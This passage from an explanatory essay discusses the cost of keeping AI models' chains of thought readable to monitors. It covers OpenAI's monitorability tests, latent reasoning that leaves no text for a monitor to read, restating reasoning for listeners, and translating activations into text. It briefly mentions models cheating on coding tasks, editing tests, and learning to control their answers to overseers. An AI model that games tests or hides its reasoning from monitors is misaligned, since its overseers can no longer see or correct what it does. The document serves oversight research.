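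The score covers 13 kinds of test in 24 settings. In some, the researchers plant a hint and check whether the monitor can tell that it changed the model's answer. In others, the monitor must identify which of a few possible methods the model used, or predict something measurable, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same further training in mathematics, science and coding. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy models of about equal capability were to monitor. In general, a small model at high effort could match a large model at low effort and was easier to monitor.

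How much we give up by keeping a model's reasoning readable depends on the comparison, as it does in most experiments on written reasoning. A made-up example with three options shows how. The compute for a response is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens it writes.

| Option | Relative size | Tokens written | Relative compute | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 70% |
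| Small model, high effort | 3 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 70% |
| Large model, more effort | 10 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 73% |

The small model uses 50 percent more compute than the first option and loses no capability. It uses the same compute as the third option but solves 3 percent fewer of the tasks. OpenAI calls both the extra compute and the lost capability a "monitorability tax". In its own results, it describes the loss of capability at equal compute as small and the improvement in monitorability as large.

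OpenAI's comparison also leaves out response time. The small model in the example may take longer to answer because it has to write five times as many tokens, one after another, though it writes each one faster. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, so some of the differences between sizes could be chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. A small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work, which would make the tax larger than it appears.

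More reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards right answers, does not yet seem to make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then hardly changed. OpenAI cautions that two runs can't rule out a decline at much larger scales.

### Giving up latent reasoning

A model built for latent reasoning passes its intermediate results forward without writing them as text. In one design, the model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back in as the next input, and it may do this many times before it writes anything. Another design runs the same layers repeatedly for each token. Running an input through 30 layers eight times, for example, gives 240 layers of sequential computation without producing any text for a monitor to read.

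In theory, latent reasoning can be much faster than written reasoning, as in the route-finding problem described earlier, but the measured gains are much smaller. Deng's models could still multiply without their written steps but lost accuracy on school word problems, and the best model in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* wrote ordinary text when tested. On this evidence, a developer who gives up latent reasoning loses some speed on narrow tasks but no accuracy on varied ones.

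These small experiments may not predict what would happen in a leading model, which is the main reason people disagree about the size of the tax. Latent reasoning is also harder to train. A developer can train an ordinary model on every token of a written text at once, but latent steps have to be computed one at a time because each depends on the one before it. If someone solves that problem, developers who refuse to use latent reasoning could soon be at a greater disadvantage. Delaney, Guest and Araujo worry in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models might reach comparable performance at lower cost once they stop reasoning in human language. The savings could tempt a company to switch even if the answers were no better.

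The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to count the harm to monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent designs, at least until researchers can read a model's internal activity about as well as its text. As long as models have to write out long plans, a monitor has a good chance of seeing those plans.

That protection is getting weaker even without a new design. AISI reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues links this ability to improvements in pretraining. Refusing latent designs would still keep the longest chains of reasoning in text, but more and more tasks would be short enough for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. The benefit of the policy could therefore shrink while its drawbacks stayed the same.

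### Restating the reasoning afterwards

Another approach is to let the model reason in any form and then produce something readable from the result. Kim and Lee's translator does this for proofs. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does it for voice assistants, which need reasoning that a listener can follow without seeing equations.

They compared an ordinary chain of thought with two ways of making it suitable for speech. In one, they prompted the model to answer in short, clear sentences without symbols. In the other, the model reasoned as usual, and a small second model restated the reasoning for a listener.

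| Percent correct | School mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary chain of thought | 94.8 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to be speakable | 87.3 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, restated afterwards | 94.8 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary chain of thought | 92.7 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, told to be speakable | 87.6 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, restated afterwards | 93.2 | 47.4 |

Telling GPT-4o mini to make its reasoning speakable lowered its college science score by 21 points, while restating lowered it by about 2. Some of the larger drop must come from reasoning less rather than from reasoning in plain speech, because the prompt asked for concise answers, and on the school problems GPT-4o mini wrote 73 words instead of 175. A fair test would give it the same number of words in both styles.

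Restating also loses some accuracy on college science, which the second model had not seen in training, and a smaller second model loses more. With a restating model of half a billion parameters, Qwen's science score fell to 42.1 percent. When the second model started only after the reasoning had finished, the listener waited about eight seconds for it to begin. Letting it restate each part as it arrived cut the wait to 2.7 seconds.

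The more serious problem for oversight is that the restatement leaves things out. The restated answers to the school problems had about 44 words, compared with more than 150 in Qwen's original reasoning. A restatement written for listeners can easily omit a passing remark about editing a test. An automated monitor should therefore read the original reasoning, and the restatement should be used for people who want to follow the argument.

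OpenAI tried giving the monitor more text to read. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor both the old and new chains of thought. This generally made the model easier to monitor, especially when its first chain of thought was short. Asking several times helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question, so the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies.

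Follow-up questions add little overhead because the developer can ask them only in suspicious cases. But the results are preliminary, and asking a model to explain its decision can lead it to give reasons that played no part in that decision, as it can with people. The method also relies on candid answers, and models could learn to control those answers.

### Translating activations into text

If a model's text can't be trusted, researchers can try to read its internal activity directly. They can have another model take the list of numbers inside the first model at some point and describe it in words. The description might include, for instance, a suspicion that the model is taking a test, even though there is no mention of a test in the chain of thought. The first model works exactly as before, so its accuracy doesn't drop, but the translation takes extra compute. The method could in principle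 work on latent reasoning too.

Researchers can't easily tell whether the description is right. Someone who doubts a translation from Chinese can ask another speaker, but nobody can read activations directly. A describing model can also write a fluent sentence that the activations don't support, much as vision models described objects in blank pictures. Researchers can check a description by planting a known fact and seeing whether the description includes it, or by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the description. These checks work best for things researchers already know to look for.

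Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, written by Jack Lindsey in December 2026, reports that the team had found it difficult to explain completely how a model works, so it was turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

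For now, translated activations can supplement a readable chain of thought but can't replace it. A developer who adopted latent reasoning today and relied on translation for oversight would be using a tool that its own makers don't trust to work alone. The two kinds of evidence are useful together because they can fail in different ways. If the reason given in a chain of thought differs from the one inferred from the activations, an investigator at least knows where to look.

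### Who would pay the tax?

Each developer may hesitate to accept the tax unless its competitors do too. Delaney and colleagues describe this as a coordination problem and consider voluntary agreements between companies, national rules and international agreements. Which of these is needed depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefit to society.

If readable reasoning adds only 2 percent to a company's computing bill, a shared norm may be enough, because the company may pay the extra to avoid embarrassment. If it doubles the bill, a voluntary agreement would probably break down as soon as one member left, and governments would have to enforce the agreement. They would also need a way to check that a company's model isn't reasoning in some hidden form. Delaney and colleagues think governments should start building ways to check before anyone knows how large the cost will be.

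The Frontier Model Forum recommends norms that companies can adopt now, such as publishing tests of monitorability and using the results when they choose algorithms, data and designs. For example, a company might reject a change that makes its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The forum also advises against training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. DeepSeek's language reward is one of the milder departures from that advice.

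The forum does not recommend that companies publish their models' raw reasoning, because public scrutiny could push companies to tidy it up. Davies and Bearman propose that outside parties get access to the reasoning and that developers disclose four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the chain of thought adds to what the monitor could detect without it. The two positions are compatible if the outside parties are auditors who keep what they read private.

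Davies and Bearman found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported all four indicators, but at least one of them had reported each indicator. Each measurement is therefore feasible for a leading developer. But the four indicators don't show how much accuracy a model loses, or how much extra compute it uses, to keep its reasoning readable. To show that, a developer would also have to publish both figures with and without the choices that keep the reasoning readable.
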